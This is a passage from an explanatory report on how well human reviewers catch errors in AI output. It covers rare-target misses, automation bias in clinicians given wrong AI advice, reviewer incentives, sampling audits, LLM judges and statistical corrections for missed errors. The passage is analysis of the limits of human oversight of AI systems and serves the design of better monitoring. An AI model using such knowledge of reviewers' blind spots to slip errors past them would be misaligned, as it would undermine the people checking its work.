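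Some researchers think the effect is easier to fix than this suggests. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct a hasty answer. If the same holds at work, letting reviewers reopen a case they have just approved would be a simple improvement, but it wouldn't help a radiologist who never looked at the right place. Wolfe's group tried seven other fixes, including making people slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

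The frequency of each kind of error also affects how often people catch it. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players weren't trained screeners, but a lawyer who corrects misquotations in AI drafts every day could still be poor at noticing an invented statute that turns up once a year.

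### Why a better system can have worse reviewers

A more accurate AI system could lower its reviewers' detection rate. If an organisation replaced a system that makes errors in 10% of its outputs with one that makes errors in 1%, and its reviewers behaved like Wolfe's volunteers, their detection rate would fall from 84% to 70%.

The new system is still safer, because escaped errors fall from 16 per 1,000 outputs to 3. They would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank, and neither Wolfe's volunteers nor the radiologists came close to that. But a manager who assumed that reviewers would still catch 84% of errors would expect 1.6 escaped errors per 1,000 outputs, about half the actual number. Reviewers also catch fewer errors for the same amount of reading, 7 per 1,000 outputs instead of 84.

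How an organisation tests its reviewers therefore affects the detection rate it measures. If half the cases in a test are faulty, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors than they would at work. The radiologists detected 88% of the cancers in the laboratory and 70% of the same cancers in the clinic.

Most of this evidence comes from people looking for things in images. The effect could be larger or smaller when people read a contract or a patient's record. Naito expects it to carry over to text, reasoning that reviewers check less when errors are rare.

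### What a second reviewer adds

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and that depends on why they miss them. The same is true of the EU's two-person check on biometric matches.

If misses are mostly lapses of attention, a second look should catch many of them. In *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025), people doing a simple search for a letter T among Ls missed 5–10% of the targets, but missing a target once barely changed the chance of missing it again. The mammogram results are also encouraging, since all six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

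Other misses recur because the target is hard to see. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports another experiment, in which people saw the same displays twice. For some displays, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. A second reviewer who struggles with the same targets as the first adds less than one whose misses are unrelated.

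Reviewers also have to work separately for their misses to be unrelated. Having two people search together was one of the failed remedies for the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra targets among the scans did not improve detection beyond what double reading by reviewers working separately achieved.

### Estimating the errors that nobody found

Two separate reviews can also be used to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from ecology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many in the next catch are marked.

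Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a batch of outputs, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 are common to both. B found 10 of A's 20 errors, which suggests that B catches about half of all errors. If B's 15 are half of the total, there are 30. In general,

estimated total = (errors A found × errors B found) ÷ errors both found

which here is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different errors, so about 5 remain. The estimated detection rates are 67% for A and 50% for B.

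With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. If the reviewers had both found 8 of the same errors instead of 10, the estimated total would be about 38, and with 12 it would be 25. Someone also has to confirm that each flag is a real error, because false alarms that only one reviewer raises will inflate the estimate.

The method assumes that the reviewers find errors independently, so that B is as likely to find an error that A missed as one that A found. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of error, they will find few of the same ones and the estimate will be too high. If both tend to miss the same errors, the estimate will be too low, which is more dangerous. Suppose a batch has 100 errors, 20 of which neither reviewer can notice, and each reviewer catches 75% of the other 80. Each finds 60, and 45 of these are found by both. The estimate is 60 × 60 ÷ 45 = 80. The reviewers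 have found 75 different errors between them, so they would conclude that 5 are left, when there are 25.

Experts with the same training can easily share a blind spot. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. Only four of them reported a picture of a gorilla that the researchers had put in one set of scans. Similarly, if none of a paper's five peer reviewers looks up its references, all five will miss an invented one. Adding a sixth who reads the same way is unlikely to help, so an organisation would need someone who checks differently to find such errors.

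## How does seeing the AI's answer change a reviewer's judgement?

People who review AI output usually see the system's answer before they have worked on the question themselves, whereas journal reviewers looking for planted errors have to form their own view of a paper. Seeing a wrong answer first can lead people to miss an error they would otherwise have caught. Researchers have studied this closely in medicine by deliberately giving doctors wrong advice.

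### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists were studying people's reliance on automated systems long before language models existed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed that work and described two overlapping problems. Complacency is poor monitoring of a machine that usually works, and it occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. Automation bias is accepting a machine's advice too readily.

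Complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias.

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the system, for example by approving a diagnosis that the patient's record contradicts. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, for example by overlooking a tumour that it did not mark. Both terms refer to the reviewer's mistakes, so they do not cover the system's own mistakes, such as leaving a precedent out of a brief it drafted.

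### Wrong suggestions about scans

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. With each scan, they saw a rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The first 10 ratings were correct, to make the system seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

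| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If a correct rating means that the radiologist caught the error, the detection rates were about 20%, 25% and 46%. (Some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion and then chosen a different wrong rating, so they may have noticed more errors than this.)

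The effect could be larger or smaller in a real clinic. No patient's treatment depended on these ratings, so the radiologists may have taken less care than usual. The higher figures also come from scans with a correct suggestion, which may have helped, so those figures don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. On the other hand, 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

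Experience may protect people more than Dratsch's results suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of "unremarkable" 19 times out of 30 without the AI and only 7 times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. With only nine readers, the study can't show that experts are immune to the AI's mistakes.

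Errors of omission can be just as serious. Sánchez describes a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. This is better evidence of harm than Dratsch's experiment, because the same readers also worked without the AI. But the study was small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

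Wrong advice from a person may mislead people nearly as easily as wrong advice from an AI. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives fluent reasons for its advice, which may make the advice more persuasive than a rating on a scale. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues report a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

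Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional references and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. Half the physicians could see the model's original advice, while the other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

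Physicians with the original advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The effect on people who read the advice was probably larger, because reading it was voluntary and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. But the comparison group had good advice, so the gap includes both the harm of being misled and the loss of that help.

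Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record what physicians thought before they saw any advice. Their system, CORA, searches guidelines and a textbook on skin disease, passes the most relevant passages to a language model, and displays the model's answer with its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question they:

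1. chose an answer alone
2. read CORA's answer and the passages it cited
3. rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer
4. kept or changed their own answer

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones. Thirty-seven of the 46 physicians improved and one got worse.

In 48 of those decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer in 31 of them (65%). They were much more likely to keep it when they thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer (23 of 25 cases, or 92%) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23, or 35%).

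These estimates are rough because there were so few cases, and the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't vary the citations at random. Questions where a wrong answer looks well supported may be harder in other ways, and physicians who were already unsure of their answer may have been more likely to see support for a different one.

It was reasonable to trust the citations, because apparent support is a good guide on average. On the 192 questions that three physicians each rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw support for its answer and 65.8% when they did not. But a physician who relies on apparent support will tend to miss wrong answers that look well sourced.

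### Better on average, worse at catching errors

AI assistance can make reviewers more accurate overall but worse at catching the AI's mistakes. There is strong evidence for the benefit in some tasks. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and the reading workload fell by 44%.

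Both effects appear in Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, which appeared on the doctor's screen in some consultations and stayed hidden in the others. The hidden suggestions let the researchers see how often doctors reached the AI's wrong diagnoses on their own.

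The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 62.3% of unassisted consultations and 74.6% of assisted ones. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctors' leading diagnosis matched it 38.8% of the time if they could not see it and 55.8% if they could. That 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The evidence for the gain in accuracy is statistically stronger, but the unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant seem more useful than it would be in a normal clinic. The study also has ties to the company that makes the assistant.

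An invented example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 wrong. Specialists working alone answer 80% correctly, both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. After seeing the AI's answers, they answer 97% correctly where it is right and 40% where it is wrong.

| | Correct where the AI is right (900) | Correct where the AI is wrong (100) | Total correct |
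|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Specialists who see the AI's answer | 873 | 40 | 913 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 91%, which is a good reason to use the system. But the specialists now catch 40 of the AI's 100 errors, and 60 escape. If the hospital had estimated the detection rate from how well its specialists do alone, it would have expected only 20 to escape. It would then have put the rate of undetected errors at 2%, below the tolerated 3%, when the real rate was 6%.

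A verifiability threshold depends on the detection rate, d, because review can improve an output only when the AI is wrong. On the other 900 questions, a reviewer can do no better than leave the answer alone. Average accuracy mostly reflects those 900, so it can look excellent even if reviewers approve everything. An organisation therefore has to measure d by showing reviewers AI answers that it knows are wrong.

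Few studies of language models in medicine report results this way. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. They recommend reporting separately how clinicians perform when the system is wrong.

A hospital that cares only about the total number of wrong diagnoses could reasonably object that the assisted specialists in the example do better than the unassisted ones, whatever happens to d. That would justify using the system as an aid, but not telling patients or a regulator that specialists reliably catch its mistakes. The total also counts all mistakes equally, and the 60 that the specialists miss could be more dangerous than the ones they used to make on their own.

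Reviewers' own skill may also decline after months of using AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, they found such growths 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. Differences in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. But if the endoscopists' skill did decline, an organisation that measures d only once will soon rely on a figure that is too high.

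### Do any remedies work?

Reviewers could write down their own answer before seeing the machine's, so that they have to notice any disagreement and decide what to do about it. The physicians in Chanda's experiment did this and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. The step may still have helped, but we can't tell because the experiment had no group that saw CORA's answer straight away.

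In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms before seeing the AI's output. Those who then changed a rating said that sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI, which suggests that the AI sometimes reassured them without making them look again.

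Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer also slows review, because the review time per output, L, can't be shorter than the time a reviewer needs to do the task unaided. That may be acceptable for a scan that takes a minute to read, but a lawyer who has to draft a contract before reading the AI's draft saves no time.

Showing sources is less burdensome, and it clearly helps people accept good advice. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 93 of 121 cases with a supporting citation and in 17 of 50 without one. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without establishing the answer, and Chanda and colleagues cite research in which even random citations raised people's trust in an answer. They suggest testing designs that flag a weak search or show whether a source proves the answer or only covers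 the same subject.

The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is mixed. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, and others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI and 7.2 points more often than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The list of five gave no clear improvement over working without AI.

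Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (75%), so some of the 7.2-point gain may come from radiologists following better advice. Chanda and colleagues, however, cite a study in which heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, made radiologists quicker to defer to it whether it was right or wrong. This is a problem for the FDA's exemption for hospital software, which assumes that a clinician who can see the basis of a recommendation can judge it.

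A warning about the particular answer may do more than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), by the team behind the GPT-4o trial, tested such a warning on 72 physicians with AI training. As in that trial, the physicians diagnosed six cases and could consult a chatbot. The chatbot, this time ChatGPT-5.1, gave advice containing deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings, and the light reflected their average.

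Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be large or barely noticeable. The score covers all six cases, so the gain could come from rejecting wrong advice more often, accepting correct advice more often, or both. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points.

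The physicians saw both signals together, so the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. The light also depends on three more AI systems. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust the diagnosis more than they would without the light. Errors that researchers write into the advice may be easier for other models to spot than errors a model makes by itself.

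Training has the weakest support of these remedies, although Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires awareness of automation bias. The physicians in the GPT-4o trial had received 20 hours of AI literacy training, but flawed advice still misled them. Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect without removing it. General warnings may also be less useful than practice on cases where the system is wrong.

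How hard an output is to check may explain some of these differences. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Sánchez suggests that AI helps in mammography partly because a radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, but if it is right, tools that make an error quick to confirm would probably help reviewers more than tools that tell them to be careful.

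### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

Reviewers also need a reason to keep looking for errors they seldom find. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, argue that more reliable AI makes it harder and more expensive for an organisation to provide that reason. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

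*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) generalises the result. Its model is much like the error condition, except that the detection rate increases with the reviewer's effort. Reviewers prefer to avoid effort, and the employer pays them according to whether the final output is correct. The payment needed to sustain any effort then grows without limit as p approaches zero.

A simplified version shows why. When the AI is right, a careful reviewer and a lazy one deliver the same correct output. If the lazy reviewer catches nothing, careful checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong and the careful reviewer notices, which happens in a share p × d of outputs. Suppose careful checking costs the reviewer c in effort for each output, and the employer pays a bonus b for each correct one. Checking is worth the reviewer's while only if

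b × p × d ≥ c, or b ≥ c ÷ (p × d)

With c at $3 and d at 60%, the bonus has to rise steeply as the system improves:

| Error rate (p) | Outputs per 1,000 that careful checking corrects | Bonus needed per correct output |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | $100 |
| 1% | 6 | $500 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | $5,000 |

The employer would have to pay this bonus on almost every output, including all those that were already correct, while careful checking prevented fewer and fewer errors, so most employers would rather accept lazy checking.

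Fining reviewers for each error they miss would give them the same incentive at less cost to the employer, because they miss few errors. But the fine would have to be as large as the bonus, and few employees could pay $5,000 for an oversight. Courts can impose fines of that size on lawyers, as in *Mata v. Avianca*.

The model assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort. Many doctors and lawyers check carefully because they care about the patient or client, so keeping them vigilant probably costs less than the model implies. Naito adds that motivation isn't enough, because even a motivated supervisor has limited time. Reviewers' beliefs about the system also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that whether a better system leads to better joint results depends on how people who misjudge its ability adjust their effort.

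The incentive problem is easier to solve if the employer pays reviewers for catching planted errors instead of for correct final outputs. Suppose it secretly plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $100 for each one caught. A reviewer who catches 60% of them earns $3,000 per 1,000 outputs, which covers the $3 of effort spent on each output. A bonus for correct outputs would cost the employer about $98,000 at an error rate of 5%, and far more at lower rates. Payment for planted errors stays at $3,000 however accurate the system becomes. For this to work, reviewers must lose money for false alarms and be unable to tell planted errors from real ones.

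## What can checking a sample of outputs prove?

An organisation that can't review every output carefully can check a random sample and estimate the overall error rate. This sampling audit can show only whether errors are rare enough to tolerate, and it doesn't correct the outputs that nobody reads. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on how many outputs people check.

### What a clean sample rules out

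Suppose reviewers check n random outputs and find no errors. The system may still make errors that didn't appear in the sample. If a share p of outputs is faulty and errors occur independently, each output has a 1 − p chance of being sound, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − p)^n.

A high error rate makes a clean sample unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

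p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small trials in which no patient is harmed. The limit is close to 3/n for samples larger than about 30, which doctors call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use the rule, under regulatory requirements, to set an upper limit on the possible risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

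If reviewers find no errors in 250 outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2%, assuming they notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reports no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, as well as how many patients they studied. If reviewers miss some errors, the 1.2% limit applies only to the rate of errors they detect. Dividing it by the share of errors they catch gives the limit on the actual error rate, so if they catch 60%, that limit is 1.2% ÷ 0.6, or about 2%.

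| Outputs checked, no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers catch every error | Upper limit if they catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.7% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.017% |

The total number of outputs hardly affects how much a sample can prove, provided the total is much larger than the sample. A clean sample of 250 is as informative about five million outputs as about five thousand. A rule that fixes a percentage, like the 5–10% of renewals in the last phase of Utah's pilot, can therefore give very weak evidence when volume is low. If physicians checked 5% of 200 renewals in a month, they would check only 10, and a clean result would leave open an error rate of up to 26%.

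A sample of a few hundred outputs can easily miss rare faults. If 1 output in 1,000 has a certain fault, the chance that a sample of 250 contains none is 0.999^250, or about 78%. Ruling out a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence requires checking about 30,000 outputs and finding no faults. At 6 minutes per output, that is 3,000 hours of reading, or 24 weeks for five people each reading 25 hours a week. If they found a single fault, the upper limit on the fault rate would rise from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of outputs checked, and they would have to read more.

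An organisation can also sample outputs after review to measure how many errors the reviewers missed. If its auditors catch every error, they would need to check about 600 outputs and find no errors to show that at most 0.5% of reviewed outputs still contain one. If they catch only 60% of errors, they would need to check about 1,000. The auditors may well catch a smaller share of errors than the original reviewers did, because errors that survive one review tend to be harder to see.

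### Acceptance sampling

Buyers of manufactured parts have long had a similar problem, since they can't test every part in a delivery. In acceptance sampling, the buyer tests n items from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than c of them are defective, where c is called the acceptance number. Requiring a sample with no defects means setting c to zero.

The chance of finding exactly k defective items in the sample is

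C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Adding up these chances for every k from 0 to c gives the chance that the batch passes. Plotted against the true error rate, this is the plan's operating characteristic curve, and it tells the buyer how well the plan separates good batches from bad ones.

NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* works through a plan that tests 52 items and accepts up to 3 defects. The table compares it with a stricter plan that tests 52 items and accepts none:

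| True error rate | Chance of passing, up to 3 defects allowed | Chance of passing, none allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.8% | 59% |
| 2% | 98.0% | 35% |
| 5% | 73.9% | 7% |
| 10% | 22.3% | 0.4% |

Either plan can fail a good batch or pass a bad one. The chance of the first mistake is called the producer's risk, and the chance of the second is the consumer's risk. If a good batch has an error rate of 1% and a bad one has 10%, the lenient plan almost never fails a good batch but passes more than a fifth of the bad ones. The strict plan stops nearly all the bad batches but fails 41% of the good ones. For an organisation choosing an AI system, the producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a useful system, and the consumer's risk is the chance of deploying one that makes too many mistakes.

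With a fixed sample size, an organisation that reduces its risk of rejecting a good system increases its risk of accepting a bad one, and vice versa. To reduce both risks, it has to check more outputs. A plan that tests 183 outputs and accepts up to 4 faulty ones would pass a system with a 1% error rate 96% of the time, and one with a 5% error rate less than 5% of the time. To design such a plan, the organisation first has to decide what error rate it would accept and what higher rate it would reject.

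These curves assume that reviewers catch every faulty output. If they catch only 60% and raise no false alarms, a batch with 10% faulty outputs looks like one with 6%, and its chance of passing NIST's plan rises from 22% to 62%.

When a batch fails, a manufacturer may inspect every item in it and replace the defective ones. NIST calculates that under this rule, on average, no more than 3.7% of the items that reach the customer are defective, however bad the incoming batches are, because the worst batches nearly always fail and are fully inspected. The workload rises steeply as quality drops, from an average of 753 items checked per batch of 10,000 when 3% are defective to 7,779 when 10% are.

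That ceiling does not hold when reviewers miss errors. If 20% of an AI system's outputs were faulty and reviewers caught 60% of errors, most batches would fail the sample check and get a full review, but about 9% of all outputs would still be faulty afterwards.

### Correcting for what reviewers miss

When a sample does contain errors, the share of outputs that reviewers flag includes false alarms and leaves out the errors they miss. It follows the same formula as the Utah physicians' disagreements with the AI:

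flagged = p × d + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

p = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (d + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 4% of outputs, catch 60% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of sound outputs (a specificity of 99%). Then the true error rate, p, is 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 5.1%. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewers flag 40, of which about 30 are faulty, and miss about 20 more faulty ones.

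The result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If specificity were 97%, the same 4% would imply a true rate of only 1.8%, and if it were 96%, the reviewers' flags could all be false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula fails if reviewers flag faulty and sound outputs equally often, because the flags then carry no information about which outputs are faulty.

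An organisation must also estimate d and specificity, which adds uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, which is indistinguishable from zero because its standard error is 3.7 percentage points. The error is this large mainly because the estimate of the test's specificity came from only 32 people without HIV.

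AI audits could easily run into the same problem. Suppose the 4% came from 1,000 outputs, the detection rate from 50 seeded errors and the specificity from 200 outputs known to be sound. The formula in the same paper then gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 8% for the true rate. This range is approximate, since *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals of this type perform poorly. The 200 sound outputs contribute more of the uncertainty than the 50 seeded errors, so this organisation would gain more from measuring false alarms more carefully than from planting more errors.

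The detection rate must also come from the same kind of work as the audit. An organisation that corrected its daily figures with the mammogram readers' laboratory rate of 88%, instead of their clinical rate of 70%, would underestimate the true error rate by about a fifth.

### Adding cheap ratings from language models

An LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs, can rate every output for much less than people would charge to read a small fraction of them. Judges make mistakes, so recent methods use their ratings to make estimates from a human-checked sample more precise, instead of replacing the sample.

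Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes two stages. The judge rates every output, and then people rate a random sample of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's error rate on all outputs + (people's error rate in the sample − judge's error rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge marks 3% of 10,000 outputs as faulty. People check a random 500 and find 4% faulty, but the judge had marked only 2.8% of those 500. The judge's rate was therefore 1.2 percentage points too low on the sample, and adding that to its 3% gives an estimate of 4.2% for all 10,000. This is slightly higher than the 4% people found because the judge marked a smaller share of the sample than of the whole, which suggests that the sample happened to contain fewer faulty outputs.

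How much human work this saves depends on how well the judge predicts human ratings. Kim measures this with R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge's ratings account for. If a study would need 200 human ratings without a judge and R² is 0.7, it can manage with 65, provided the judge rates 2,000 outputs. Adding more judge ratings soon stops helping. The number of human ratings can never fall below

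n* × (1 − R²)

where n* is the number needed without a judge, so in this case it can't fall below 60.

A judge can agree with people nearly all the time and still have a low R² if errors are rare. Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty, and a judge catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of sound outputs. It agrees with a perfect reviewer on almost 99% of outputs, but its R² is only about 0.35, so it could save at most about a third of the human ratings.

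Kim also finds that people should rate more outputs of the kinds where the judge predicts their ratings poorly. In an example with 500 outputs of each of two kinds, the judge's R² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The most efficient plan has people rate 33 of the first and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. A poor allocation needs 195 ratings for the same precision. These savings depend on a pilot study to estimate R², and if the pilot overestimates it, the organisation will collect too few human ratings.

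Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They had eight language models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions on two benchmarks, giving 56 pairings on each, and corrected the judges' verdicts with a version of the Rogan–Gladen formula. Only 6 of the 56 pairings on one benchmark, and none on the other, needed fewer human labels than having people check a random sample. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84% of the time when it judged GPT-5.5, but measuring its errors took four times as many human labels as checking a random sample.

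The two papers disagree partly because they use human labels differently. Choi and colleagues estimate how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, then divide by the gap between the two, so a small gap magnifies every uncertainty in the calculation. Kim's method only needs the average difference between the judge's and people's judgments of the same outputs, so it is probably the safer choice for an organisation that doesn't know how good its judge is.

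### Auditing while the system runs

An organisation that uses a system every day will want to look at the audit results as they arrive. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals are valid for a single look at a sample whose size was fixed in advance. A manager who checks every week and stops the audit as soon as the results look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, offer intervals that remain valid however often anyone looks. The method works as follows:

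1. LLM judges rate each output as it arrives.
2. A program sets the chance that a person will audit it. The chance is higher where earlier audits suggest that the human verdict is hard to predict, but it is never zero.
3. A random draw with that chance decides whether the person audits it.
4. Each audited output counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so one with a 5% chance stands for 20 outputs.
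5. The interval is updated after each output, and the audit can stop once the interval is narrow enough.

The interval comes from an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of the error rate, a gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were the true one. In a fair game, a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20. When a gambler reaches $20, the method discards the value they bet against, and the remaining values form the interval.

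The guarantee depends on the random human audits, not on the quality of the judges. Suppose every judge misses a type of fault that affects 2% of outputs, and the program gives those outputs a 5% chance of an audit. People will see about one in twenty of these faults, but each one counts as twenty, so on average the estimate includes the full 2%. If people audited only the outputs that the judges flagged, they would never see this type of fault, and no calculation could correct the estimate. Poor judges widen the interval but don't make it invalid. In simulations, the intervals stayed valid when the judges were biased, made the same mistakes as each other, or all failed on the same 8% of cases.

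In the same simulations, having people check the outputs on which the judges disagreed gave markedly worse estimates of an overall rate than having them check outputs picked at random with equal chances.

Gao and colleagues also tried the method on data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two answers and choose the better one. They estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the same answer as the person, which was about 62% of the time. Reaching an interval 10 percentage points wide took about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best rival method. Being able to look at the results at any time requires many more labels than looking once, however. Someone willing to fix the sample size in advance and look once could get an interval that narrow from a plain random sample of about 360.

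Gao's and Kim's methods treat human labels as correct. If reviewers miss 40% of errors, the methods will precisely estimate how many errors those reviewers would report, not how many there are. Choi and colleagues show how to extend the correction to account for reviewers' mistakes, and point out that auditing more outputs cannot remove the uncertainty about how reliable the reviewers are.

### How courts came to accept sampling

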